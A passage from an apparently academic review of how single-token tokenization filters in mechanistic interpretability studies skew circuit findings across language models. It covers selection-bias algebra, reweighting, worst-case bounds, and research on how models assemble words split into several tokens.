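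You can't tell much about how strict the filter was from the length of a list. Xu's list is less than half as long as Wang and colleagues', but Xu's three tokenizers appear so similar that checking all of them probably ruled out few extra names. The starting names, and which of them the tokenizers split, matter more. Neither Wang and colleagues nor Xu reports how many names they ruled out.

Byte-pair encoding is more likely to give a string its own token if the string is common in its training text, and some groups' names are more common there than others'. Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, studied US first names in four models, including BERT and GPT-2, and found that names borne mostly by women and by non-white people appeared less often in the models' training text. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and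 Nancy*, report that the race, ethnicity and gender associated with a name correlate strongly with its frequency and its number of tokens. A list of single-token names will therefore tend to over-represent names common among white Americans, and men's names to some extent, even if nobody considered demographics when compiling it.

The imbalance grows when each sentence needs two names. As a hypothetical example, suppose a pool of names is split evenly between groups A and B, and the tokenizer keeps 60% of A's names whole but only 20% of B's. Group B then makes up a quarter of the names left after filtering, and only about 6% of randomly generated sentences contain two group B names, compared with 25% before filtering.

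An and Rudinger also tried to separate the effects of demographics and token count by swapping names in questions about social situations. Both affected the models' answers after they controlled for the other factors. Wolfe and Caliskan found that the internal representations of infrequent names varied less across contexts. Neither study concerns the indirect-object task, where the model only has to repeat a name from the prompt, so neither shows that the circuit fails on split names. But they give a reason to test split names before describing the circuit as one for names in general. This matters most for anyone using the circuit to study bias, since the filter removes many of the names that such a study would be about.

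Some parts of the circuit probably apply more widely. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-2 small on repeated sequences of random tokens, and the duplicate-token and induction heads still attended to earlier occurrences, so they do not depend on common names or even real words. But they tested the name movers' copying only on names from their list, where all three heads copied correctly over 95% of the time. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) examine whether the circuit holds for other prompt formats, but changing the sentence around a single-token name does not show how the name movers would copy a name that spans several tokens.

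## How filtering biases a claim that a mechanism replicates

In the studies so far, tokenization requirements have removed verbs, capitals, years and people's names. In each case, the error this can cause depends on how many items are removed and on whether the component under study matters more or less for them than for the items that remain.

### The error in one model's average

For a given model, let $S_i$ be 1 if item $i$ in the pool survives filtering and 0 otherwise, and let $E_i$ be the effect of a given component, such as an attention head, on that item. This effect might be how much worse the model does when a researcher switches the head off. Items with split answers have no logit difference, so $E_i$ has to use a measure that also covers them, such as the probability of the complete answer.

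A study reports the average effect over the surviving items, which is the sum of all the products $S_iE_i$ divided by the number of survivors. Dividing both by the size of the pool gives the pool average of SE over P(S = 1), the share of items that survive. Subtracting the pool average of E then gives the error:

$$\frac{\overline{SE}}{P(S=1)} - \overline{E} = \frac{\overline{SE} - P(S=1)\,\overline{E}}{P(S=1)} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(S,E)}{P(S=1)}$$

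A bar means an average over the whole pool. The last step uses the definition of covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. If the component tends to matter more for surviving items, the covariance is positive and the reported average is too high. If survival is unrelated to the effect, the covariance is zero and the reported average is correct.

An equivalent formula is easier to apply:

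$$\text{error} = P(S=0) \times \left(\overline{E}_{\text{kept}} - \overline{E}_{\text{lost}}\right)$$

If half of the items are missing and the component's average effect on them is 0.3 lower than on the rest, the reported average is 0.15 too high.

Pollsters have the same problem when some people do not answer. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derives the covariance formula for any sample average and points out that it is pure algebra. It holds even if nothing about the selection is random and each person would either always respond or never respond. A tokenizer is exactly such a case, since it splits a given name the same way every time. Meng also writes the error as a product of three factors:

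$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here ρ is the correlation between survival and effect, f is the share that survives, and σ is the standard deviation of the effect across the pool. A researcher can calculate f from the tokenizer alone, but cannot estimate ρ from the surviving items, because S is 1 for all of them.

The number of missing items is therefore a poor guide to the size of the error. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse in Social Science Surveys* (2013) describes a review of 59 studies that found very little correlation between a survey's nonresponse rate and its bias. In one comparison, a survey with a 25% response rate and a more thorough one with a 50% rate gave statistically indistinguishable results on 77 of 84 measures. Likewise, a filter that removes a tenth of an item pool may bias the result more than one that removes most of it.

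### A worked example with the knowledge-conflict counts

The item counts that Pandere and colleagues report for their knowledge-conflict study show how large the error could be. Suppose, for illustration, that a head in each of Llama, Qwen and Gemma has an effect of 0.8 on every item about sport and 0.2 on every other item.

| Items averaged | Sport | Other | Average effect | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
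| Surviving set for Llama and Qwen (764) | 532 | 232 | 0.62 | +0.27 |
| Surviving set for Gemma (870) | 532 | 338 | 0.57 | +0.22 |
| Full pool (2,146) | 532 | 1,614 | 0.35 | none |

The second formula gives the same error. Llama loses 1,382 of the 2,146 items, or 64%, and the head's effect on the lost items is 0.20. The error is 0.64 × (0.62 − 0.20), or 0.27.

Gemma appears to differ from the other two by 0.05, although the head does the same thing in all three. Both averages differ from the pool value by four or five times that much. A researcher who only compared the models with each other might reasonably call the small difference a replication and not notice the larger error that the models share.

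In Meng's terms, the correlation between survival and effect is 0.77 for Llama and 0.70 for Gemma. With 764 items picked at random, it would typically have been about 0.02 in either direction. A single item drawn at random from the pool would have a typical error of 0.26, so the 764 surviving items give a slightly worse estimate than one random item.

More items of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval around 0.62 without moving the estimate towards 0.35. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves." In a population as large as the US electorate, Meng estimates, a correlation of −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump in 2016 and reporting that support would make answers from 2.3 million people no more accurate than a random sample of about 400. In a pool of 2,146 items, a correlation that small would be harmless, but an effect that differs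 between categories can produce a far larger correlation.

Circuit studies often publish a ranking of heads instead of the averages behind it, and the mix of items left after filtering can change that ranking too. If a second head had an effect of 0.6 on every item, the first head would rank above it in Llama, at 0.62, and below it in Gemma, at 0.57. The two models would then have different top heads despite having the same mechanism. On the full pool, the second head would rank well above the first in both models.

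### Separating mechanism from composition

Two models' averages can differ because the component behaves differently on the same items, or because the items differ. If $w$ is the share of a model's surviving set in category c, and $E$ is the average effect in that category, the gap between models a and b splits into two parts:

$$\overline{E}_a - \overline{E}_b = \underbrace{\sum_c w_{a,c}\,(E_{a,c} - E_{b,c})}_{\text{mechanism}} + \underbrace{\sum_c (w_{a,c} - w_{b,c})\,E_{b,c}}_{\text{composition}}$$

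In the example, the mechanism part is zero because every category has the same effect in both models. Sport makes up 69.6% of Llama's set and 61.1% of Gemma's. The composition part is therefore 0.085 × (0.8 − 0.2) ≈ 0.05, which is the whole gap.

The same split helps explain why a deployed model gets worse on new data. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) divides the change into a part due to different inputs and a part due to a different relationship between inputs and outcomes. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) adds that this calculation requires comparing the datasets on a distribution of inputs that both cover. If Gemma had some items about authors and Llama had none, Llama's effect in that category would be unknown, so the sum could not include that category.

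Researchers who have the effect for each item don't need categories. The calculation is simplest when one model's surviving set contains the other's. Gemma's 870 items include all of Llama's 764, so the researcher averages Gemma's effects over those 764. The gap between the models on the 764 items is due to mechanism, and the change in Gemma's average between the 764 and the 870 items is due to composition. If neither set contains the other, the researcher averages both models' effects over the shared items, and each model has its own composition part. If the sets share no items, as could happen with addition problems, this calculation is impossible.

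The mechanism part applies only to the shared items, and it includes anything else that differs between the models on those items, such as different target words for the same fact or a prompt that is two tokens longer in one model. If the models differ in both mechanism and composition, the size of each part in the category formula also depends on which model supplies the weights.

Whether a mechanism appears to replicate also depends on how researchers compare the circuits. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained small transformers to predict steps in synthetic logic proofs, so they could keep the tasks fixed while varying the comparison. Two versions of a model shared few groups of connections, sometimes barely more than expected by chance. The same circuits overlapped much more when Sheng and Fu compared their top ten attention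 heads. But many heads had tied scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random instead of by a fixed rule. Two models' circuits can therefore seem to match or differ for reasons unrelated to tokenization, and comparing the models on shared items would not remove those reasons.

### False replication and false divergence

Small changes to the example produce the other mistakes. The table compares Llama with a second model each time. The head's effect in Llama is always 0.8 on sport and 0.2 elsewhere, so Llama's reported average is 0.62 and its true pool average is 0.35.

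| Second model | Head's effect in the second model | Reported average | Pool average | Mistaken conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | same as in Llama | 0.57 | 0.35 | the models differ |
| Qwen | same, except 0.9 on people's names | 0.62 | 0.58 | the models agree |
| Gemma | 0.8 on sport, 0.33 elsewhere | 0.62 | 0.45 | the models agree |

In the Qwen row, the models differ greatly on the 703 items about people's names, but the filter removes all of those items, so comparing the models on shared items cannot show the difference. Adding a third or fourth model that also loses these items would make the replication look stronger without testing it.

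In the last row, the composition of the sets hides a real difference between the models. The head matters more outside sport in Gemma than in Llama, but Gemma's set has fewer sport items, and these effects cancel out. Using only the 764 shared items does help here, because Gemma's average would be 0.66 and the gap would appear.

A study can also report every number correctly and still claim too much, for example by presenting the average of 0.62 as a finding about factual recall in general. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) recommend that researchers state their estimand, the exact quantity that would answer their question. In their pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than the evidence supported. One common pattern was extending a finding from one set of prompts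 to others. Joshi and colleagues call these potential gaps because a word like "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a causal claim.

Economists have had a similar argument. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, criticizes colleagues who cannot measure a policy's effect on everyone and so measure it on whichever group the data cover. Manski compares them to a drunk who looks for a lost key under the lamppost because the light is better there. Researchers who find a circuit using only single-token answers are less open to this criticism if they describe it as a circuit for single-token answers.

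Noise is a separate problem, and the only one here that more items of the same kind would solve. Suppose the effect varies between capitals with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average over Llama's 20 surviving capitals then has a standard error of 0.07, compared with 0.02 for all 218 in the pool. Two models with independent errors would have to differ by about 0.19 on those 20 items before chance became an unlikely explanation. If the same capitals are hard for both models, comparing the models item by item gives a more precise estimate of the difference. The 532 sport items probably involve far fewer than 532 different sports, so they provide less independent evidence than a standard error of 0.01, calculated the same way, would imply.

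### Claims about size and claims about family

When models of different sizes share a tokenizer, as the Pythia models do, the composition part due to tokenization is zero. The error in each model's average remains, though, and it can vary with size because E does. Suppose the head in a small model again has an effect of 0.8 on sport and 0.2 elsewhere, and in a larger model of the same family the effect elsewhere rises to 0.5. The average rises from 0.62 to 0.71 on the 764 surviving items, and from 0.35 to 0.57 on the full pool. The study would find growth of 0.09 instead of the true 0.23, because most of the change is in items that the filter removes. It might well report that the mechanism hardly changes with scale.

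Comparisons between families can have both this error and a composition error. Because different tokenizers can split the same prompt differently, it is also unclear whether the models are being tested on the same item. Using shared items removes the composition error but not the other two problems. Considering tokenization alone, a reported difference between sizes is therefore more trustworthy than a reported difference between families. Reported agreement is no more trustworthy in one case than in the other, unless the families' tokenizers differ enough to let different kinds of items through.

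### Why reweighting has limits

Survey organizations often correct an unbalanced sample by giving more weight to the groups it under-represents. In a US survey on adult education, women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex solved the problem, according to the National Research Council.

A researcher could do the same with the knowledge-conflict items. Llama keeps 20 of 218 capitals, so each surviving capital would count as 10.9 items. Each surviving headquarters item would count as 5.7, each language item as 1.6 and each sport item as 1. In the worked example, this gives Llama and Gemma exactly the same average, 0.42, so the false difference disappears.

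The correction makes the result noisier because a few items carry much of the weight. The usual measure of this, the effective sample size, is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. For Llama's 764 items, it is about 344. *Nonprobability Samples for Small Area Estimation* (2026) notes that this measure covers only the noise from unequal weights, not any remaining selection bias.

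Some bias remains, since 0.42 is above 0.35. The 0.42 is the average for the 1,443 items about sport, languages, headquarters and capitals. The other 703 items are people's names, and no surviving item can represent them. For authors, the weight would be 500 divided by zero, which is undefined.

Even within the four remaining relations, reweighting assumes that the surviving items resemble the missing ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random", meaning that within a category, whether an item is missing is unrelated to its effect. Manski considers it rarely credible outside ideal randomized experiments. In an example from the National Research Council, the assumption fails because people who do volunteer work are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overestimate volunteering. This difference also exists within demographic groups, so weighting by those groups cannot remove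 it.

Capitals could have the same problem. The filter doesn't use a head's effect directly, but it keeps mostly well-known cities, which a model may recall differently from obscure ones. The excluded items would then be missing not at random, because a city's fame influences both its tokenization and the effect. Weighting by how often each name appears in text would help only if some of the rarer names passed the filter.

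No reweighting of the surviving items can correct for an effect of splitting an answer into several tokens, because the filter removes every item with a split answer. If a model uses an extra component to assemble such answers, that component has no role in any surviving item, whatever the item's category or frequency.

### Worst-case bounds

Bounds are still possible when weights are not. Manski's approach is to assume nothing about the missing outcomes except the range they can take. If the effect always lies between 0 and 1, the pool average is lowest when every missing item has an effect of 0 and highest when every one has an effect of 1:

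$$P(S=1)\,\overline{E}_{\text{kept}} \;\le\; \overline{E} \;\le\; P(S=1)\,\overline{E}_{\text{kept}} + P(S=0)$$

The width of this range equals the share of missing items. The range of possible BERT scores calculated earlier from Goldberg's discarded verbs is one example. The measure must be a proportion or something else with fixed limits, such as the share of items on which switching off a head changes the answer. A logit difference has no upper or lower limit, so it can't be bounded this way.

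In the worked example, the bounds are 0.22 to 0.86 for Llama and 0.23 to 0.82 for Gemma. Both contain the true value of 0.35, but they are too wide for us to learn much about the head. *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data* (2026) shows that, in general, when data are missing not at random, bounds of this kind cannot be narrowed without further information or assumptions.

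Researchers can narrow the bounds by making an assumption about only some of the missing items. *Using Missing Types to Improve Partial Identification* (2016) does this for a study of HIV in Malawi, where some test results were missing because of careless record-keeping or because people had moved away. It treats those cases as missing at random and bounds only the rest. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) uses a similar combination, relying on the limits of the outcome for cases that had no chance of selection.

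For Llama, a researcher could reweight within the four relations that have survivors and bound only the effect on people's names. This narrows the range to 0.28–0.61, the same as Gemma's, and the reported average of 0.62 falls just outside it. Even if the head had the largest possible effect on every author and founder, the average over the full pool would be lower than the study reported. This conclusion depends on the surviving capitals, headquarters and languages being typical of their categories, but not on any assumption about names.

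Bounds can also show what a comparison is able to prove. Suppose two models have the same surviving set and their averages differ by d. Without further assumptions, this establishes a difference across the whole pool only if

$$d > \frac{P(S=0)}{P(S=1)}$$

If 90% of the items remained, a gap of more than 0.11 between the two models' averages on them would be enough to show that the models differ across the pool. Only 36% remain for Llama and Qwen, so the gap would have to exceed 1.8, which is impossible when the effect lies between 0 and 1. Results on those 764 items alone therefore can't show whether the two models differ or agree across the pool, since the models' averages on the missing items might be as much as 1 apart.

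Manski argues that bounds this wide accurately describe what the data can establish, and that a precise figure is no better if it depends on an assumption nobody believes. The standard objection is that such wide bounds are useless. Manski reports that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a worst-case calculation for surveys in 1954, later dismissed it for this reason. For interpretability, the useful compromise is probably to publish the bound next to the reported average, so readers can see how much depends on the missing items.

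Measuring the missing items is better still, where a method allows it. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tests how well different tools predict whether changing a prompt would change a model's answer. Its filters, which are unrelated to tokenization, mainly removed vague predictions. They left 1,294 of 4,433 predictions for one model, 1,497 of 4,041 for another and 1,076 of 3,972 for a third. Because the excluded predictions were still usable, the researchers could rerun everything without the filters. Tools that read a model's activations still did no better than reading the transcript alone. But the rerun changed another result. Models trained to make these predictions had only matched a reference model, Opus, on the filtered data, but they beat it on the vaguest predictions, which the filters had removed.

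### What counts as the same mechanism

A claim that a mechanism replicates generalizes across models as well as items. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) asks what justifies extending a finding from one model to others, and what it means for two models to have the same circuit. A head's location is not enough to establish this, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Trott proposes five ways circuits can correspond. The last column of the table below applies them to tokenization.

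| Correspondence | Two circuits match if their components | What a tokenization filter could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | the job may be narrower than its name, such as recalling sports and not facts in general |
| Developmental | appear at the same point in training | models may learn rare answers later than common ones |
| Positional | sit at a similar depth | other layers may handle the missing items |
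| Relational | interact with other components in the same way | connections that join the tokens of a split name |
| Configurational | occupy similar regions of weight or activation space | a region found with common words may not fit rare ones |

Trott regards function as the minimum standard and the other four as additional evidence. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) make the related point that an algorithm can be more stable than the heads that carry it out, citing Tigges and colleagues' work on Pythia. They also argue that every conclusion about a mechanism depends partly on how researchers chose to measure it. A tokenization requirement is one of those choices, and it affects claims about algorithms as much as claims about heads.

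Trott defines a model by its architecture, initial parameters and training data, and mentions in a footnote that prompts could be another source of variation. The covariance formula concerns variation across prompts. How often effects vary between items is an empirical question, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes as largely unexamined in earlier work on circuits.

Trott considers the objection that automated tools may soon find circuits in any new model, which would reduce the need to generalize from old ones. Trott replies that researchers would still need a theory of how the models resemble each other. Automation would not solve the tokenization problem either, because a tool that runs only on the items that survive each model's filter will miss the same items every time. Another objection is that interpretability may only ever describe individual models. In that case,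 the composition of each model's set would matter less, because nobody would be comparing averages across models, but the error in each model's own average would be unchanged.

Trott's own experiment avoids the filter because it has no answers to score or paired prompts to align, so it can use every sentence. It covers "1-back" heads, which attend to the token just before the current one, in Pythia models of four sizes with nine random seeds each. Trott ran the models on ten ordinary English stories of about 1,000 words and averaged each head's attention to the previous token. The heads emerged at about the same time in every model, after roughly 1,000 training steps (2 billion tokens), but in different layers. In larger models they appeared slightly earlier and their attention to the previous token became stronger.

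Tokenization cannot have produced those differences between sizes, either through composition or through missing items. The finding is weaker, though, because attention patterns alone do not establish what a head contributes to the model's predictions. Extending the experiment to other model families would also be harder than it looks, because at the end of a year such as 1923, a 1-back head would attend to a single digit in Qwen but to a group of three digits in Llama.

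## Whether the excluded items would show a different mechanism

A filter biases an average only if the component under study behaves differently on the excluded items. Most of the evidence on this is indirect, because the usual methods cannot score those items. Some comes from experiments that vary the items in other ways, and some from work on how models process words that their tokenizers split.

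### Variants of the same task

In the study where they kept arithmetic only for Llama, Rai and colleagues tested whether modest changes to a task alter the circuit. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, varying the number of entities, the sentence structure or the kind of word without changing the underlying question. For the indirect-object task, for example, they used three people instead of two, or "Person X" and "Person Y" instead of names. In entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and must complete "Box D contains the". They lengthened this list from two objects to eight and, separately, asked about each position in a list of eight. The other two tasks were addition, in symbols or in words, and continuing a repeated sequence.

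For each variant, Rai and colleagues used 600 prompts to find a circuit, the 5% of connections with the highest estimated effect, and kept another 200 for testing. They then compared pairs of variants that differed in one respect. They counted a circuit as transferring if it was about as faithful on the other variant's test prompts as that variant's own circuit. They counted a transfer as failed only if the shortfall was larger than the choice of test prompts could explain.

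| Task | Variants | Pairs tested | Transfer in both directions | In one direction | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 7 | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 17 | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 3 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 32 | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, counting each pair once for every model tested. This figure depends heavily on entity binding, which supplies three-quarters of the pairs. Among the other tasks, 15 of 35 pairs transferred in both directions.

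Some of the failures were large. In Qwen2.5-7B, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the best evidence for separate mechanisms. Transfer in only one direction is harder to interpret, because one mechanism might include the other or the two might only partly overlap.

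Comparing the circuits' connections is less informative than testing transfer. The median overlap (Jaccard index) was 0.45 for pairs that failed to transfer in either direction, 0.55 for pairs that transferred in one direction, and 0.54 for pairs that transferred in both. Low overlap is therefore associated with failure in both directions, but overlap can't be used to tell one-way transfer from full transfer.

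A circuit with a high faithfulness score can also combine several mechanisms. Rai and colleagues mixed addition and entity-binding prompts in equal numbers and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B. That circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as the scores of the circuits found on each task alone. The addition circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on addition, so the method had combined connections from two different mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also warn that averaging over a dataset may only partly recover a mechanism the model uses on only a few items. The few capitals left in the knowledge-conflict study may be such items.

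One proposed method groups prompts by which connections matter for each prompt, then finds a circuit for each group. This separated the two variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. For the other pairs, it did not consistently give clearer results than random groups.

None of the 32 variants tests the effect of splitting an answer into several tokens. The experiment shows that a change as small as asking about a different place in a list can alter the circuit, so splitting a name might alter it too. But the sequence-completion results show that some changes make no difference.

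### Common and rare words in Pythia

A single-token filter mainly selects for frequency, and *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tested frequency directly in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy from a repeated sequence, predicting D after "A B C D … A B C". Because the words have no meaningful connection to one another, the researchers could change them without changing the task.

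They counted how often each token occurs in Pythia's training text and built four pools of 703 lowercase words, from less to more frequent, with the same mix of word lengths in letters. The frequencies span a factor of about 150. A fifth condition, the control, drew words from all four pools in proportion to frequency. In each of the five models, they searched for a circuit three times per condition, with new words each time, which gave 75 circuits.

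At first, the circuits appeared to depend on word frequency. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words were bigger. Two circuits from the same pool also shared slightly more connections than two from different pools, for example 0.385 against 0.366 in the largest model. From these results alone, a researcher could have reported separate mechanisms for common and rare words.

Whether the differences mattered depended on the evaluation method. Many studies use what the paper calls source-level evaluation, which keeps all of a component's outgoing connections active if any of its connections is in the circuit. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected connections. In the largest model, the connections common to all five conditions gave an accuracy of about 12% at edge level and 97% at source level. The source-level figure is higher because it includes the effect of connections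 outside the circuit.

At edge level, the researchers tested what the extra connections do by adding those found in only one condition's circuit to the common core. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on the condition the connections came from and by 73.3 points on the others. Across the five models, the benefit to other conditions was 81% to 97% of the benefit to the original one, so connections that looked specific to rare words helped almost as much with common words.

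In the four larger models, a circuit containing every connection found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the gap between the common core and the full circuit. When the researchers swapped the internal state at the final position between two prompts, the output of these four models followed the swapped-in state at least 94% of the time, whether or not the prompts used words of similar frequency. They conclude, with good evidence, that the different circuits perform the same computation.

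They also checked that their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to copy a word from the prompt after one cue and to recall a memorized answer after another. In six models, separate experiments confirmed that the two rules used different components. Connections found for one rule gave no benefit on the other. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement in Pythia gave nearly the same result as the copying task. Transfer was 94% to 99%, although one model showed a small but statistically significant advantage for the condition used to find the circuit.

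In this work, repeated searches on the same pool found noticeably different connections, but the resulting circuits performed almost identically on each other's test prompts. If the same is true of Rai and colleagues' method, random variation between searches is unlikely to explain the fall in faithfulness they report, from 0.93 to 0.27. Low overlap between two circuits is poor evidence of two mechanisms if each circuit still works on the other's prompts.

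Frequency still had two effects that matter for a filtered dataset. In the largest model, circuits found on the two more frequent pools reached only 71.7% accuracy on the less frequent ones, compared with 92.1% in the other direction. The researchers attribute this to the larger circuits for rarer words. A circuit found only on common words can therefore be incomplete for rarer ones, even if the model uses one mechanism for both. On subject–verb agreement, however, the asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. The models also reached their final prediction in later layers for rarer words, so measuring at a fixed layer could make the same mechanism look different.

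The main limitation here is that every word was a single token, which excluded words too rare to have their own token. The rarest pool had only 97 suitable lowercase words, so the researchers analysed it separately from the matched comparison. The results make it less likely that frequency alone gives the excluded items a different mechanism, at least for copying and agreement, but they cannot show what happens when the tokenizer splits a word.

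### How models assemble a word from its pieces

*Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues, 2024) provides early evidence on split words. Llama-2-7b's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", none of which means north or east. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to identify the current token and its neighbours at each layer. At most positions, the probes could still identify these tokens after the early layers. But at the last token of a multi-token word or a name such as "Star Wars", their accuracy on the current and previous tokens fell sharply.

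They interpret this erasure as a sign that the model is replacing the pieces with a representation of the whole word. This evidence is indirect, because a linear probe can fail even when the information remains in another form. They studied only two Llama models and only well-known names. When they used erasure to extract a list of whole units from Wikipedia text, about 45% of the sequences they found with Llama-2-7b were multi-token words or named entities, compared with only 5% with Llama-3-8b.

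Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole-word representations of words split into several tokens. They took the activation at a word's last token and inserted it into the prompt "Repeat this word twice", where the word would have gone. Given activations from layers 5 to 7, Llama-2-7b reproduced 64% of multi-token words in full from that single vector. It could not reproduce another 22.6% from any layer. Those words may have no whole-word representation, or this method may fail to detect it.

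Kaplan and colleagues also compared attention at single-token words and at the last token of multi-token words. In layers 1 and 2, the last token of a split word attended significantly more to the tokens just before it, which are pieces of the same word. In later layers, it attended to them less. This fits a process in which the model first combines information from the pieces and then mostly stops attending to them.

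In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) used activation patching to find out which parts of Llama-2-7b reconstruct words from their pieces. They split words that the model's tokenizer normally keeps whole, so they could compare the split word's activations with those of the intact word. Some splits worked much better than others. The model reconstructed "poor" well from "po" and "or", but "error" poorly from "err" and "or".

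These two words have the same last piece, so any difference at that position must come from the first. In thousands of such pairs, Busigin and Pinter copied the second layer's attention output from a successful word to an unsuccessful one. This closed 53% of the gap between the unsuccessful run and a full reconstruction of the successful word. For pairs with the same first piece and different endings, such as "folder" and "food", copying the attention output closed only 1% of the gap. Copying the output of the same layer's MLP, which processes each position separately, closed 53%. Attention therefore brings information from the earlier piece, and the MLP combines it with the last one.

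They found the same division of labour in twelve models from eight families, but at different depths. Models with rotary position encoding, which lets attention use the distance between tokens directly, needed one to five layers to close 80% of the gap. Models that learn a separate vector for each position, as GPT-2 does, needed five to ten. Longer words also took more layers. In Llama-2-7b, two-token words reached the 80% mark by layer 2 and six-token words by layer 6, counting layers from zero.

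### The extra stage for split words

When a name is a single token, its input vector already identifies it. If the tokenizer splits the name, the input vector at the last position identifies only the last piece, and the model has to combine this with information from the earlier pieces before later components can use the whole name. A circuit found on single-token names will probably omit the components that do this, because those names don't require this step.

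Single-token words also undergo some early processing. Busigin and Pinter applied the same attention patch to ordinary two-word phrases, such as "the cat" and "a cat", where the last word is a single token. The patch closed about 6% of the gap, compared with 51% for split words on the same measure. Attention passes some information between neighbouring whole words too, but assembling a split word depends on it far more.

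If assembly succeeds, the later layers receive a vector close to the one they would receive for an intact word, and they could process it in the same way. A filter would then hide the assembly stage but might leave the measured effect of a late attention head roughly correct. If assembly fails, the later layers work with different information. Busigin and Pinter ranked split words by how closely their late activations matched those of the intact word. The model's top prediction for the next token matched its prediction after the intact word 78% of the time in the best fifth and 24% of the time in the worst. The bias could therefore be small for familiar names that the model reconstructs well and large for others.

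Busigin and Pinter needed an intact version of each word for comparison, so they excluded every word that the tokenizer always splits. These are the rare words, technical terms and names that a single-token filter would remove, and the paper says the mechanism may or may not apply to these words. Kaplan and colleagues tested naturally split words, but they did not trace a circuit for a task that uses them.

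### Copying tokens and copying words

The model assembles a split word's meaning when the word appears in the prompt. If the answer is also split, the model has to write its pieces in order, as some models do with the digits of a sum. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* that copying such words can involve two kinds of attention head. Token heads attend to the next token and copy it. Concept heads attend to the end of a multi-token word, where the model has assembled its meaning, and help to copy the whole word.

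To find the concept heads, they gave a model a sequence containing a word such as "waxwing", which splits into the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing". They patched each head's output just before the model would write "w" the second time, then measured whether this made the later token "ax" more probable. A head that raises the probability of "ax" at that stage is probably carrying the whole word rather than only its next token.

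Removing concept heads from Llama-2-7b made it worse at translating and producing synonyms, but not at literal copying. Removing token heads stopped it from copying random tokens, but it could still translate. It could copy ordinary English words after either removal, because it could use one kind of head when it lost the other. Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b behaved similarly, but the effects of removing token heads from Pythia-6.9b were less clear.

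Feucht and colleagues then repeated the removal experiment while controlling for word length. They saw the same pattern for single-token words, but removing concept heads separated translation from literal copying less clearly. They suggest that token heads may also help with meaning when a word is a single token. This is the closest available evidence that the mechanism changes with the number of tokens. Single-token and multi-token words still use both kinds of head, so the change is one of degree, but a study restricted to single-token words could underestimate how much concept heads matter.

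### One-token place names in Arabic

A study of Arabic found that single-token items were harder, although they have seemed easier so far. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) compiled 58,086 names of people, places, foods and other things associated with Arab or Western culture. They put the names into natural sentences in Arabic and English and asked models to pick them out.

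Llama-3.3-70B identified 81% of Arab place names in Arabic text, compared with 96% of Western ones. In English, it identified about 99% of both. Naous and Xu break down results by token count for three models (Llama-3.3-70B, JAIS-13b and ARBERT). All three did worst on Arab place names that were a single token, especially if the name was also an ordinary word. For example, a place name pronounced "matrooha" also means "proposed". Accuracy improved when the tokenizer split the name into several pieces, and the gap between ambiguous and unambiguous names narrowed. The problem was clearest in ARBERT, which was trained only on Arabic and has a vocabulary of 93,000 tokens.

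Naous and Xu think the cause is that a tokenizer merges frequent words into single tokens, so the place and the ordinary word have the same input representation. This cannot be the full explanation, because a split word can also have the same tokens in both senses. Frequency probably matters as well. Ambiguous words are most likely to get their own token when they have a common everyday meaning, and that meaning will appear in a model's training data far more often than the place name. In line with this, accuracy in Arabic fell for names that appeared more than a million times in a large web corpus. Naous and Xu also found that models with very large Arabic vocabularies did worse on one-token names, but those models differ in many other ways.

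The study measured accuracy, not mechanisms, so it does not show that ambiguous names use a different circuit. However, it shows that researchers cannot assume which way a single-token filter will bias their results. In English, the filter mostly keeps common names that models handle well. In Arabic, it could keep more of the names whose meaning the model has to work out from context. A correct-answer filter might then remove many of those names, narrowing the set further.

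### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have run the same circuit analysis on matched single-token and multi-token items in several model families. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2026) came close, but in only one model, Qwen3-8B. It studied how the model copies a name from the prompt into its answer, and included 50 one-token names and 50 two-token names in case the model copied longer names differently.

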